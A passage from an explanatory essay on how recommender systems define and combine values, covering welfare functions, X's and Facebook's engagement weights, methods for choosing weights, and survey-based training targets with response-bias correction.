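Even a partial inversion can be useful. Correcting clicks for an item's position, for example, improved search engines. Another remedy is to survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to their answers, and apply that relationship to everyone else. Adding more objectives is not enough, because balancing clicks against shares still doesn't measure what the person wanted unless someone knows how each relates to it. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms must account for psychological biases to reflect what users prefer.

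### What people say on reflection

A second view treats the person's considered judgment as the authority on what is good. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and lets platforms choose how to serve them, but it ranks the evidence for those preferences. The best evidence is the settings and controls that people adjust themselves. Where there are none, the accounts a person follows can indicate a lasting preference, and some platforms run surveys. Predictions that extend survey answers to other users are a reasonable substitute. Engagement is not sufficient evidence, and a design has failed if many users regret their time on the platform or report a loss of self-control.

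Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a platform could show people a summary of their past month, give them time to think, and ask how well it matched their goals. The case for such judgments is that they are better informed than a click and come after the temptation has passed. But most people never touch the controls, so the evidence that the Knight-Georgetown Institute trusts most is available for the fewest users. People who use the controls may also want different things from those who don't. Reflective answers can also be wrong. Someone who says they want more documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be, and may enjoy the evening less if the system recommends more.

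### What raises their welfare

On a third view, choices and opinions matter because they are evidence of whether people end up better off. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) takes this position from welfare economics, which studies how to share limited resources among people with their own interests. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that learning systems in social settings always allocate something scarce, such as jobs, attention or accurate predictions. Someone decides how much each person's gain counts. Economists call this decision-maker the social planner, who may be a manager, a government or an imaginary figure.

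On this view, a person can be worse off because of something they chose freely, such as a long drive to a disappointing restaurant. But the view needs a measure of being better off, and most available measures use choices or survey answers, which have the problems described earlier. Rosenfeld and Xu also list older criticisms, including that welfare economics has to compare one person's utility with another's. They mention Amartya Sen's capabilities approach as an alternative, which is based on what people are able to do and achieve. Under Sen's approach, a jobseeker could be better off with five real options than with one, even if they end up in the same job either way.

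### What an institution's mission requires

A public broadcaster or a library may have duties beyond giving its current users what they want. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that some news organisations hold licences that require them to support a public interest defined in statute. A defender of this view would say a library should keep minority-language books even if few borrowers ask for them, because the public set it up partly for that purpose. At Sweden's public broadcaster, editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, which gives the ranker information it could not get from clicks.

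Radio Télévision Suisse, part of Switzerland's public broadcaster, has tried writing such a mission down for the people who choose its films. Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro (2026), in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media*, score each available film from 0 to 1 on five signals: likely audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels, and how soon the broadcasting rights expire. The utility is a weighted sum,

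U(film, slot) = Σᵢ wᵢ(slot) × signalᵢ(film, slot)

with weights that add up to one and depend on the channel, day, hour and season. The system learns the weights from which films the schedulers accept, and a scheduler can also mark which signals matter for a particular slot. It then proposes a shortlist, and a person makes the choice.

The researchers tested the learned weights on 75 past scheduling decisions. In 74 of them, the top ten included a film that met the schedulers' own rules for the slot, such as family films on Saturdays. Fixed weights set by experts managed this in 69, and ranking by audience alone in 61. The fixed weights found the exact film that the schedulers had picked in 15 cases, the learned weights in 14, and audience alone in two. The learned weights tended to favour diversity and expiring rights, while the fixed ones favoured novelty, and Maëtz and colleagues conclude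 that the choice between them depends on the organisation's priorities.

The function captures only part of the mission. The paper lists local productions and viewers' long-term trust among the concerns of public media, but the function has no separate signal for either. And because the weights come from schedulers' decisions, the inversion problem applies to schedulers as it does to viewers, and the weights reflect a tired scheduler's habits as well as the mandate.

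### Over what period

The four views can imply the same judgment of a recommendation over one evening but different judgments over a year. Suppose a language lesson is worth −0.2 to a learner on the evening they take it, because it is dull, and +0.05 on each of the next 30 days. A utility that covers only that evening gives the lesson −0.2, so the recommender would reject it. One that also covers the next 30 days gives it −0.2 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.3.

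According to Stray and colleagues (2022), most recommenders in use predict only the immediate response to the next slate, and people may take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender. A two-week experiment can therefore miss much of the effect. But in a longer experiment, the recommender's effect is harder to isolate because other things happen to people in the meantime.

### Sums and constraints

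Once a team knows what it values, it has to specify how those values combine. Suppose a public broadcaster's app has two slots to fill from three articles, and its editors have scored each article on its value to readers and its contribution to public life.

| Article | Value to readers | Civic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football report | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Celebrity interview | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Council budget | 0.3 | 0.6 |

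One team scores each slate by adding its value to readers and 0.5 times its civic value. Football and the interview score 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.55, while football and the budget score 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.40, so the app shows football and the interview. Another team maximises value to readers under the hard constraint that the slate's civic value is at least 0.5. This rules out football and the interview, which have a civic value of 0.1, and the best remaining slate is football and the budget.

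A weight of 0.9 would have made football and the budget the top-scoring pair under the sum too. But suppose the next day's council story is a planning notice with the same civic value and a reader value of only 0.1. With that weight, football and the interview score 1.59, and football and the notice score 1.44, so the sum drops the notice. The constraint keeps it, although the loss in reader value has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. A sum lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in the other, at a rate set by the weight. A constraint requires a minimum of civic value however much reader value is lost, and it gives no credit for exceeding that minimum, so a second civic article gets no credit for its civic value. On a day without civic news, the constraint may be impossible to meet, and the team then needs a fallback.

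Constraints suit legal duties and rights, because no amount of enjoyment for other people should justify violating them. Values can be summed when a large enough gain in one justifies a small loss in another.

### A minimum chance of benefit

A team can also set a minimum threshold for each recommendation and show nothing that falls below it. Uğurel and Yabe studied this for leisure trips, where a bad suggestion costs time and fuel that nobody can refund. They write the net utility of a trip as

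U = V − C + ε

where V is the enjoyment of the activity, C the cost of getting there and back, and ε whatever the system cannot observe. Their first rule allows a recommendation only if P(U ≥ 0) ≥ α, meaning that the chance of the trip being worthwhile reaches a chosen level α. Their second rule allows it only if expected regret stays below a ceiling, where regret is the utility of the best available activity minus that of the recommended one. If no candidate passes, the system stays silent and the person chooses alone.

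The study simulates 250 travellers, all of whom drive, in an invented city laid out as a grid. The recommenders learned from 59 simulated days, and the results are from the sixtieth, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | Mean net utility | Trips with negative utility | Recommendations withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
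| Chance of benefit at least 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% |
| Chance of benefit at least 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Limit on expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

The standard recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than they would have been on their own. The regret rule cut this to 31.3%, a reduction of about a fifth, although the paper describes it as roughly 30%. The paper also says that the filters close about two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and perfect knowledge, but the figures in the table give about half. A threshold as strict as 0.9 makes the system recommend nothing, so people lose its good suggestions along with the bad ones.

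These results show that withholding suggestions can help under the simulation's assumptions, but not how much it would help in a real city. The filter estimates travel costs with the same formula that determines the travellers' actual costs, an advantage no real platform has.

The first rule also ignores how large the gains and losses are. The health page described earlier, which seriously harms one person in ten, easily passes a threshold of 0.6, although its expected value is negative. A flood warning that matters to 5% of readers fails a threshold of 0.3 if it slightly annoys everyone else. A probability threshold therefore works best when gains and losses are similar in size. Expected utility and expected regret both account for size.

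### Adding up across people

When a policy serves many people, the team needs a social welfare function, which turns everyone's utilities into one number. Rosenfeld and Xu start from a weighted average,

welfare(π) = E[ w(x) · u(x; π) ]

where u(x; π) is the utility of person x under the policy π and w(x) is the weight the planner gives that person. Equal weights give the utilitarian average. Other functions penalise inequality by subtracting a multiple of the variance, multiply the utilities and take the nth root for n people (Nash welfare), or count only the worst-off person, an idea that comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Here are three policies and their utilities for three readers:

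| Policy | Utilities | Average | Average − 0.1 × variance | Nash | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 9, 8, 1 | **6.00** | 4.73 | 4.16 | 1 |
| Q | 9, 5, 3 | 5.67 | **5.04** | **5.13** | 3 |
| R | 6, 5, 4 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | **4** |

Each policy wins under at least one function. Weights can also change the winner. If the third reader counts double, the weighted totals are 19, 20 and 19, so Q beats P.

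With a multiplier of 0.2, the variance penalty ranks utilities of 2, 2, 2 above utilities of 2, 2, 12, although the second policy harms nobody and helps one person a great deal. The minimum ranks the two equally, and both the average and Nash welfare rank the second higher. Doubling all of one reader's utilities doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies, which partly avoids the problem of comparing utilities between people. However, Nash welfare requires positive utilities and a meaningful zero for each person. The loss among the worst-served fraction of users, discussed earlier as a remedy for neglected minorities, lies between the average and the minimum.

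Asking people for their own utilities gives them a reason to exaggerate. Rosenfeld and Xu warn that users will overstate their need for a good recommendation if the system favours those who report the greatest need. Content creators have a similar incentive to claim that their work is relevant to everyone.

### From a value to a measure

All these formulas need numbers for things like civic value. In 2021 Stray and colleagues found a common pattern in how large platforms had produced them. Staff identify a concept, such as clickbait, and operationalise it by finding a procedure that detects instances, usually a model trained on human-labelled examples. Then they adjust the recommender to show more or less of it. For clickbait, companies first used simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed, and later found that models trained on human labels worked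 better.

The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues describes the work in more detail, using the example of a news recommender whose operator wants readers to understand several political perspectives. The example is a composite drawn from the researchers' experience, because companies publish little about how they do this work. The operator plans to show more diverse articles, assuming that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more makes them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed, so the first of seven steps is to look for unintended consequences, such as readers reacting against opposing views and becoming more hostile.

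The second step is to develop a metric. The team wants constructive disagreement, so it asks human raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" It then trains a model on their answers to predict how raters would judge any list. The third step is to compare designs. The team could place related articles from other viewpoints under each story or change the ranking. If it changes the ranking, the fourth step is to build the prediction into the ranker. This is difficult because diversity is a property of a whole list, and most rankers score one article at a time.

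Fifth, the team tests the change on old data and then on a small group of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company have to negotiate whether the tradeoff is worth it. Sixth, they set guardrails, such as a limit on how far any later change may reduce diversity, so that another team doesn't accidentally undo the work. Seventh, raters keep checking whether the model still matches their judgments, and surveys of hostility between political groups test whether readers are becoming more tolerant.

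The metric in the second step may be unreliable, for example if two raters disagree about the same list. It may lack validity if raters approve any list that has one article from each party, even a poor one. It may also be unfair. For example, time spent on a page overstates the satisfaction of older readers if they read more slowly. Finally, it may lack legitimacy if the people affected do not accept how the operator chose it. Two metrics can predict the outcome equally well but differ in legitimacy, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them.

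### Who decides

By default, the designers decide what counts as a good outcome. Stray and colleagues object that this addresses the problems designers and their friends happen to notice, and favours the designers' moral views. Burke and colleagues recommend interviewing each group, starting with the operator and working outwards, until new interviews bring up no new values. They also cite research in which practitioners said they had little freedom to consult so widely, even when they thought it would be useful.

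In a working example from a service that delivers surplus food, donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. For each delivery, the service used the models to rank the options and combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it is ranked. The researchers reported that the food reached recipients more fairly and that people saw the new system as fairer. However, a small service with identifiable groups is an easier case than a video platform with a billion users. Somebody also still chose which groups would vote and how much each vote would count.

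Stray and colleagues conclude that no method of adding up preferences is neutral about values. Someone has to choose the options, the voters and the rights that no vote may override. For a public institution, some of those choices belong to a legislature or regulator, so an engineer who sets a weight of 0.5 on civic value may be making a decision that the law assigns to someone else.

### Can one number hold it all?

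Many people doubt that values such as free expression and safety can be measured on the same scale. They think it makes no sense to ask how many insults a good debate is worth, and that a formula for calculating the answer obscures a moral choice. Researchers who build such measures partly agree. Burke and colleagues say that no single measure suits every system, and Stray and colleagues say that there is no single definition of value for recommenders to follow.

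The usual reply is that the ranker makes the trade anyway. Stray and colleagues note that a real recommender must at some point commit to particular measures and the trade-offs that follow. Rosenfeld and Xu add that even average accuracy implies how benefits should be distributed, since it counts every person's correct prediction equally. A feed does have to choose, but this does not show that good choices follow one consistent weight. Suppose editors prefer the council budget to the celebrity interview on Monday, which implies a weight above 0.8 on civic value. On Tuesday they choose the interview over a council story with a reader value of 0.4 and the same civic value of 0.6, which implies a weight below 0.6. No single weight fits both decisions. The editors may have been inconsistent, or they may have had a good reason that the two scores omit, such as having covered the council the day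 before. Writing the function down at least exposes the conflict so that they can discuss it.

Another reply is to delay combining the values for as long as possible. A team can put rights into constraints, track several metrics side by side, and discard any policy that another beats on one metric without losing on the rest. Economists call the remaining policies the Pareto front. In the table of three readers, though, P, Q and R are all on it, because each is better than the others for somebody. The team still has to make the hardest choice, which is among these three, before the next reader opens the app.

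## Combining predicted behaviours into one weighted score

Large platforms usually settle such trade-offs with a weighted score. A model predicts how likely a person is to like a post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total:

score(person, post) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(behaviour i | person, post)

The sum may also include expected amounts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula from leaked TikTok documents that combines the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play with the expected playing time.

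The weighted score has the same form as the public broadcaster's sum in the earlier example, but its terms are predictions of behaviour rather than editors' judgments of value. Each weight therefore has to reflect both how much the platform cares about a behaviour and how well that behaviour indicates that the person valued the post.

### Two posts

Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 4% and 2%. If a like is worth 0.5 and a reply is worth w, the scores are:

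- A: 0.5 × 0.10 + w × 0.005 = 0.050 + 0.005w
- B: 0.5 × 0.04 + w × 0.020 = 0.020 + 0.020w

A and B have equal scores when the weight of a reply is w = 2. The app shows A first if the weight is lower and B first if it is higher. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 1 for a like and 4 for a reply would also produce a tie.

If the reply model doubles every probability, as in the earlier calibration example, this has the same effect as doubling the reply weight, and the order flips at w = 1. A team that chose a weight of 1.5 so that A would come first gets B instead. A team that tunes its weights by experiment may compensate for the error without noticing it. If engineers later correct the reply model but keep the old weight, replies will count half as much.

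An error that affects only some posts is harder to fix. Suppose the model predicts A correctly but gives B a 2% chance of a reply when the true chance is 0.5%. With a reply weight of 5, B scores 0.12 and ranks above A, which scores 0.075, although B should score 0.045. Lowering the weight would correct the order of this pair but would also push down posts that do start conversations.

### X's formula

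X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. In the accompanying description, updated on 15 May, X (2026) lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author. The other four are marking a post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, which push a post down.

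X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, and that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) now learns what is relevant from each person's history. People still set the weights on the predicted behaviours. The transformer scores each post without access to the other candidates, so the scores are consistent and reusable but can't account for overlap between posts. After computing the weighted sum, X lowers the scores of repeated authors and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.

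The January and May releases did not include the production weights. The scoring code, quoted in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*, multiplies 18 predictions by constants with names such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT, but a reader can't tell from the names alone whether post A or post B would come first. Researchers complained that the January release was of little use for understanding the platform, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

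*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working weights on 13 August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, describes about sixty predictions. The table applies some of the weights to an imaginary post.

| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Invented prediction | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | +0.025 |
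| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | +0.010 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | +0.010 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 10 seconds | +0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

Viewing time has the smallest weight but contributes the most to the total score. Rare actions have large weights because they would otherwise hardly affect the total. The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

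The summed score is then adjusted. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the reader follows. With X's weights, post B scores 0.12 and post A scores 0.075. If B comes from an unfollowed account that already has a post higher up, B's score falls to 0.12 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.056, and A ranks first.

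Other steps give one little-seen post from a small account a chance to appear and spread out posts that are too similar. Posts with a negative total are given scores in a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. Without this step, multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would move the post up.

In 2023, Twitter published weights for ten behaviours. A like was worth 0.5, as it is in the August code, but a reply was worth 13.5. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* gives the weights as about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the author engaged with. The August code rewards conversation differently, by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and reader follow each other. The fall from 13.5 to 5 doesn't necessarily mean that X now values replies less, because the weights apply to predictions from different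 models. Weights also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* used leaked documents to report how many points each type of interaction earned. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, so an angry comment could earn as much as a kind one. Multipliers adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected.

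Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned Facebook that year that the change was helping divisive content spread and giving publishers a reason to make more of it. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in the European Union felt forced to be more negative, which led them to more extreme policies. These complaints show that producers were responding to the weights, or believed they had to. They do not measure how much effect the algorithm had, and both publishers and parties had an interest in blaming it.

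Before the 2018 change, Facebook had already made every emoji reaction, including anger, worth five likes. It later found internally that the weight on anger increased misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut that weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, with no loss of activity. In August 2021, Facebook said it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

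### A model of how to choose weights

Milli and colleagues ask what the weights should be if behaviours differ in three ways:

- Value-faithfulness: how much more likely people are to show the behaviour towards something they value on reflection than towards something they don't.
- Noise: how much the model's prediction would vary if it had learned from a different sample of data.
- Strategy-robustness: how costly it is for producers to provoke the behaviour without making anything better.

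In their model, two producers compete for first place in front of one user, who values item 1 more than item 2. The prediction for behaviour j on item i is

yⱼ(i) = v(i) + bⱼ(i) + ξⱼ(i) + eⱼ(i)

where v is the item's true value, b the user's bias towards that behaviour on that item, ξ random noise with variance σⱼ², and e the producer's effort to provoke the behaviour. Value-faithfulness is the expected gap between the two items' predictions when neither producer makes any effort:

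VFⱼ = [v(1) + bⱼ(1)] − [v(2) + bⱼ(2)]

The system ranks the items by the weighted sum of their predictions, and the user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first. Without effort, the difference between the two scores has a mean of Σ wⱼVFⱼ and a variance of 2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ², because each item has its own noise. So

P(better item first) = Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The best weights make the fraction as large as possible, and they are

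wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4. The formula gives clicks a weight of 1 and likes a weight of 2/4 = 0.5, although likes are the more faithful signal. With these weights, the better item ranks first 84% of the time. Weighting by value-faithfulness alone lowers this to 80%, and using only one of the two behaviours lowers it to 76%.

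Next, Milli and colleagues let the producers respond. Effort eⱼ costs a producer ½Aⱼeⱼ², and a larger Aⱼ means that the behaviour is harder to manipulate. Each producer wants to maximise the chance of coming first minus the cost. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing their effort alone, both choose

eⱼ = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ

where f measures how much a small gain in score changes the chance of coming first. Since both producers make the same effort, it cancels out of the ranking. The best weights for the user stay the same, and strategy-robustness has no effect on them.

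The producers have still paid for the effort. Their average utility is

½ − ½ f² Σ wⱼ² / Aⱼ

Under the best weights for producers, this increases with both strategy-robustness and value-faithfulness. Producers waste the most effort when predictions are moderately noisy. When predictions are very noisy, the ranking is close to random and manipulation isn't worth the effort. When they are very precise, the better item is so likely to win that a little extra effort changes almost nothing.

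When the team chooses which weights to test, a behaviour that is both less faithful and noisier than another should get less weight for the user's sake. A faithful behaviour that the model predicts badly may also deserve less weight than a less faithful one that is more predictable. To protect producers from wasted effort, the team should favour behaviours that are hard to provoke.

The result that manipulation doesn't matter to users depends on the strong assumptions that both producers face the same costs and that their effort changes neither the item's value nor the user's experience. If one newspaper refuses to write misleading headlines, effort no longer cancels out and the worse article may rank higher. Misleading headlines also waste readers' time even when every newspaper uses them. Milli and colleagues note that the result fails when effort improves the item. In simulations with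 more than two items, their formula came close to the best weights when all the valued items had the same average predictions, but not when the items varied.

A team also has to measure the three properties. Milli and colleagues suggest estimating value-faithfulness by asking people whether they valued particular items. If people liked 10% of the items they valued and 2% of the others, the estimated value-faithfulness of likes is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. (The paper's formula divides both counts by the total number of answers, which doesn't produce the conditional probabilities that the text describes.) A team can estimate noise by retraining the model on resampled logs and checking how much its predictions change. Strategy-robustness is the hardest to measure because producers take time to adapt. Interviews with producers may be the best evidence.

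Milli and colleagues tested the user's formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They had no survey answers, so they treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued the other five reactions by how strongly they correlated with it. For each month in 2017, they ranked links with weights estimated from the previous month's data. The formula produced more value by this measure than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's weights of 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction. Its top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites.

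The improvement in value is weak evidence because it depends on the assumption that "love" reactions measure value. The results for misinformation and site quality are more convincing, since neither was part of the formula. But Facebook had added random noise to the data for privacy, with a standard deviation of 22 for likes and 10 for each of the other reactions. Some of the formula's preference for "love" and "wow" over likes may therefore come from noise that Facebook's own engineers would not face. The test also reranked past data, so it could not show how readers or publishers would have responded to the new ranking.

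### Clicks that people merely tolerate

A click is an especially poor sign of value when people keep watching something they don't want. Zou, Sun and colleagues call this tolerance in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2026). It begins when someone hesitates, unsure whether an item interests them, and ends when they feel they have wasted their time.

They ran two surveys through a Chinese community for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted after spending a long time on something that turned out to be uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The experience is therefore familiar to this group, but people often say they will leave a service and then stay.

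Zou and colleagues also looked for tolerance in logs from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On Taobao they measured it by counting clicks that led to no purchase, saved item or addition to the basket. On Kuaishou they looked for people who watched a smaller share of each video than usual. People with more tolerance in one week were more likely to become less active the next. But on Taobao, tolerance and activity were both counts of clicks. Someone who clicks unusually often one week tends to click less the next anyway, so the pattern there does not show that tolerance drove people away.

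The field study is stronger evidence. On a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users, a click had counted as a success however briefly the person watched. Zou and colleagues kept the ranking model but changed its labels. If someone clicked and then watched a smaller share of the video than their own average, the click became a tolerance sample. Two groups of users got a model that treated these samples as if there had been no click. For two other groups, the samples counted as weak successes, with the loss

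L = −Σ(full successes) log p − Σ(tolerated clicks) β log p − Σ(no click) log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of a success and β lies between 0 and 1. The further the viewing fell below the person's average, the smaller β was. Each group had 80,000 users, with a control group of similar size, and each test lasted seven days.

| Group | Tolerated clicks count as | Change in next-day retention | Change in time spent |
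| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No click | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | No click | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak success | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak success | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The gains are smaller than the daily swings, which ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. The paper's averages also differ somewhat from the simple means of its daily figures (0.63%, 0.37%, 0.18% and 0.78%). No single group's result is convincing, but retention rose on 21 of the 28 days, which suggests a small real effect. Time spent fell in three of the four groups, so a team that judged the change by time spent would probably have rejected it.

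The label is still crude. Someone may stop a recipe video early because they found the ingredient they needed, and anyone whose viewing varies will have some videos below their own average, even if they enjoyed them all. Zou and colleagues didn't ask users in the field study whether they were more satisfied, and users may return the next day out of habit. The study still shows that a team can improve a score without changing its weights, by predicting a more meaningful behaviour than a click.

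### Setting the weights

Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights, using their own judgment, user surveys and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on randomly chosen groups of users. Judgment can account for things missing from past data, such as how publishers will try to exploit a new weight. Weights chosen by judgment are also easy to inspect and dispute, but a particular number is hard to justify. X's bonus of 15 for replies to mutual followers reflects a wish for more conversation between friends, but that wish would justify a bonus of 10 or 20 equally well.

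Experiments can show which weights work better, but there are too many combinations to test. If a score has 15 weights, one can be fixed because only their ratios matter. With five possible values for each of the other 14, there are 5¹⁴ combinations, or about six billion. Zou and colleagues could barely detect a change in retention with 80,000 users per group, so even a large platform can test only a few sets of weights against an outcome like that. The test also needs a measure of success. According to a leaked document, Facebook based its weights for interactions on experiments that measured their value to the person who posted the content, which may differ from their value to the reader. Producers also have little reason to change what they make when an experiment covers only a small share of users, so it will miss much of the manipulation that follows a full launch.

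A third option is to fit the weights to a slower outcome, such as a survey answer or whether the person is still active a month later. In the simplest version, a regression finds the weights for which Σ wᵢ × behaviourᵢ best predicts that outcome. YouTube has replaced this kind of hand-weighted formula with a learned one. Fitting gives each weight a meaning, such as the expected change in satisfaction when someone replies, and it can show that a popular behaviour predicts nothing useful.

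However, a behaviour can predict a good outcome without causing it. Suppose 95% of heavy users and 50% of light users are still active a month later, whether or not they reply to posts. If heavy users make up 80% of the people who reply and 30% of those who don't, 86% of repliers remain active compared with 64% of the others. A regression on these data gives replies a large positive weight, although encouraging people to reply would not keep anyone on the platform. Comparing repliers with non-repliers separately among heavy users and light users removes this error, but a team may not know which differences between people to adjust for. Randomly varying which posts people see gives better evidence, but it sometimes shows them worse posts.

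Fitting weights works best for common behaviours, because rare ones provide too little data. If one view in 10,000 leads to a report, a survey covering 50,000 views will include about five reports, so the team will have to set the weight for reports largely by judgment. For likes and viewing time, it can use the fitted weights as a starting point for experiments.

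## Using surveys and delayed outcomes as the target

A team can also train its ranker directly on a slower outcome, such as whether people were satisfied or whether they still use the service months later. These outcomes are closer to what people value than likes or replies are, but they provide much less data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that their short-video platform asks about satisfaction on roughly 0.5% of views and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view yields a watch time.

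Retention data are easier to collect than survey responses, but they arrive late and are a weak measure of any one recommendation. If someone sees 200 posts in a week and is still active a month later, all 200 get the same label, including the ones they disliked. People also stop visiting because of exams or holidays. Logs rarely show regret, so a team usually has to ask users about it.

### Predicting the answers people didn't give

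When answers are rare, a team can train a model to predict what each person would have said. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe such a model at Google. The survey asks people to rate something they recently watched or read, and the model learns from features of the person, the item and the context. Training minimises

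L = Σ(answered surveys) ℓ(actual answer, predicted answer)

where ℓ can be the squared difference. The system then predicts an answer for every candidate and uses it in the ranking alongside predictions of engagement.

Facebook Reels, which uses a similar model, asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from one to five how closely a video fits their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that the model surfaces more niche, high-quality videos and improves engagement, retention and satisfaction. But because the question is only about interests, the model may learn to score a betting video highly for a gambler even if watching it leaves them worse off.

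A bigger problem is that the people who answer differ from those who don't. In Google's data, about 2% of surveys got a response, and the response rate was higher where satisfaction was higher. If regular users answer 3% of the time and occasional users 1%, a regular user who receives a survey is three times as likely to be counted in the results.

| Group | Surveyed | Liked the video | Answers | Positive answers |
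| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular users | 5,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 120 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 200 | 140 |

In the survey, 140 of 200 respondents (70%) liked the video, but only 60% of all viewers did. Another video that 65% of each group liked would score 65% and rank lower, even though a larger share of viewers liked it.

The usual correction divides each answer's loss by the probability that such a person would respond:

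L = Σ(answered surveys) ℓ(actual answer, predicted answer) / P(response | person, item, context)

Each answer from a regular user now counts as 1/0.03 = 33.3 people and each answer from an occasional user as 1/0.01 = 100. The estimate becomes (120 × 33.3 + 20 × 100) / 10,000 = 60%, which is correct. Large weights make training unstable, so Christakopoulou and colleagues cap them and accept some bias. A cap of 50 would raise the estimate in this example to 67%. In a live test, their correction reduced dissatisfying experiences, most clearly among users who rarely answer surveys.

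The correction assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to answer whether or not they liked the video. Suppose all 10,000 people look alike to the model, and 3% of the 6,000 who liked the video answer but only 1% of the others do. That produces 180 positive and 40 negative answers, or 82% satisfaction, when the true figure is 60%. The correction gives every answer the same weight, so the estimate stays at 82%. Christakopoulou and colleagues say the corrected estimate is unbiased when the predicted response rates are accurate, but here it is wrong even though the predicted rate of 2.2% is right. Paying a random sample of non-respondents to answer would show how large the error is.

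### Training on questionnaires and behaviour together

*SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also uses a model to fill in missing questionnaire answers. Li, He and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, object that such a model learns offline, so the ranker is slow to adapt to new answers. Their system, EASQ, continuously updates the ranker from both behaviour and answers.

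A small box under the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Updates from behaviour vastly outnumber updates from answers and can overwhelm their effect, so EASQ uses low-rank adaptation to give the answers their own small set of parameters. The main model uses the output of these parameters, but errors in predicting behaviour cannot change them.

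The training loss has three parts:

L = L(behaviour) + λ₁ L(answers) + λ₂ L(transfer)

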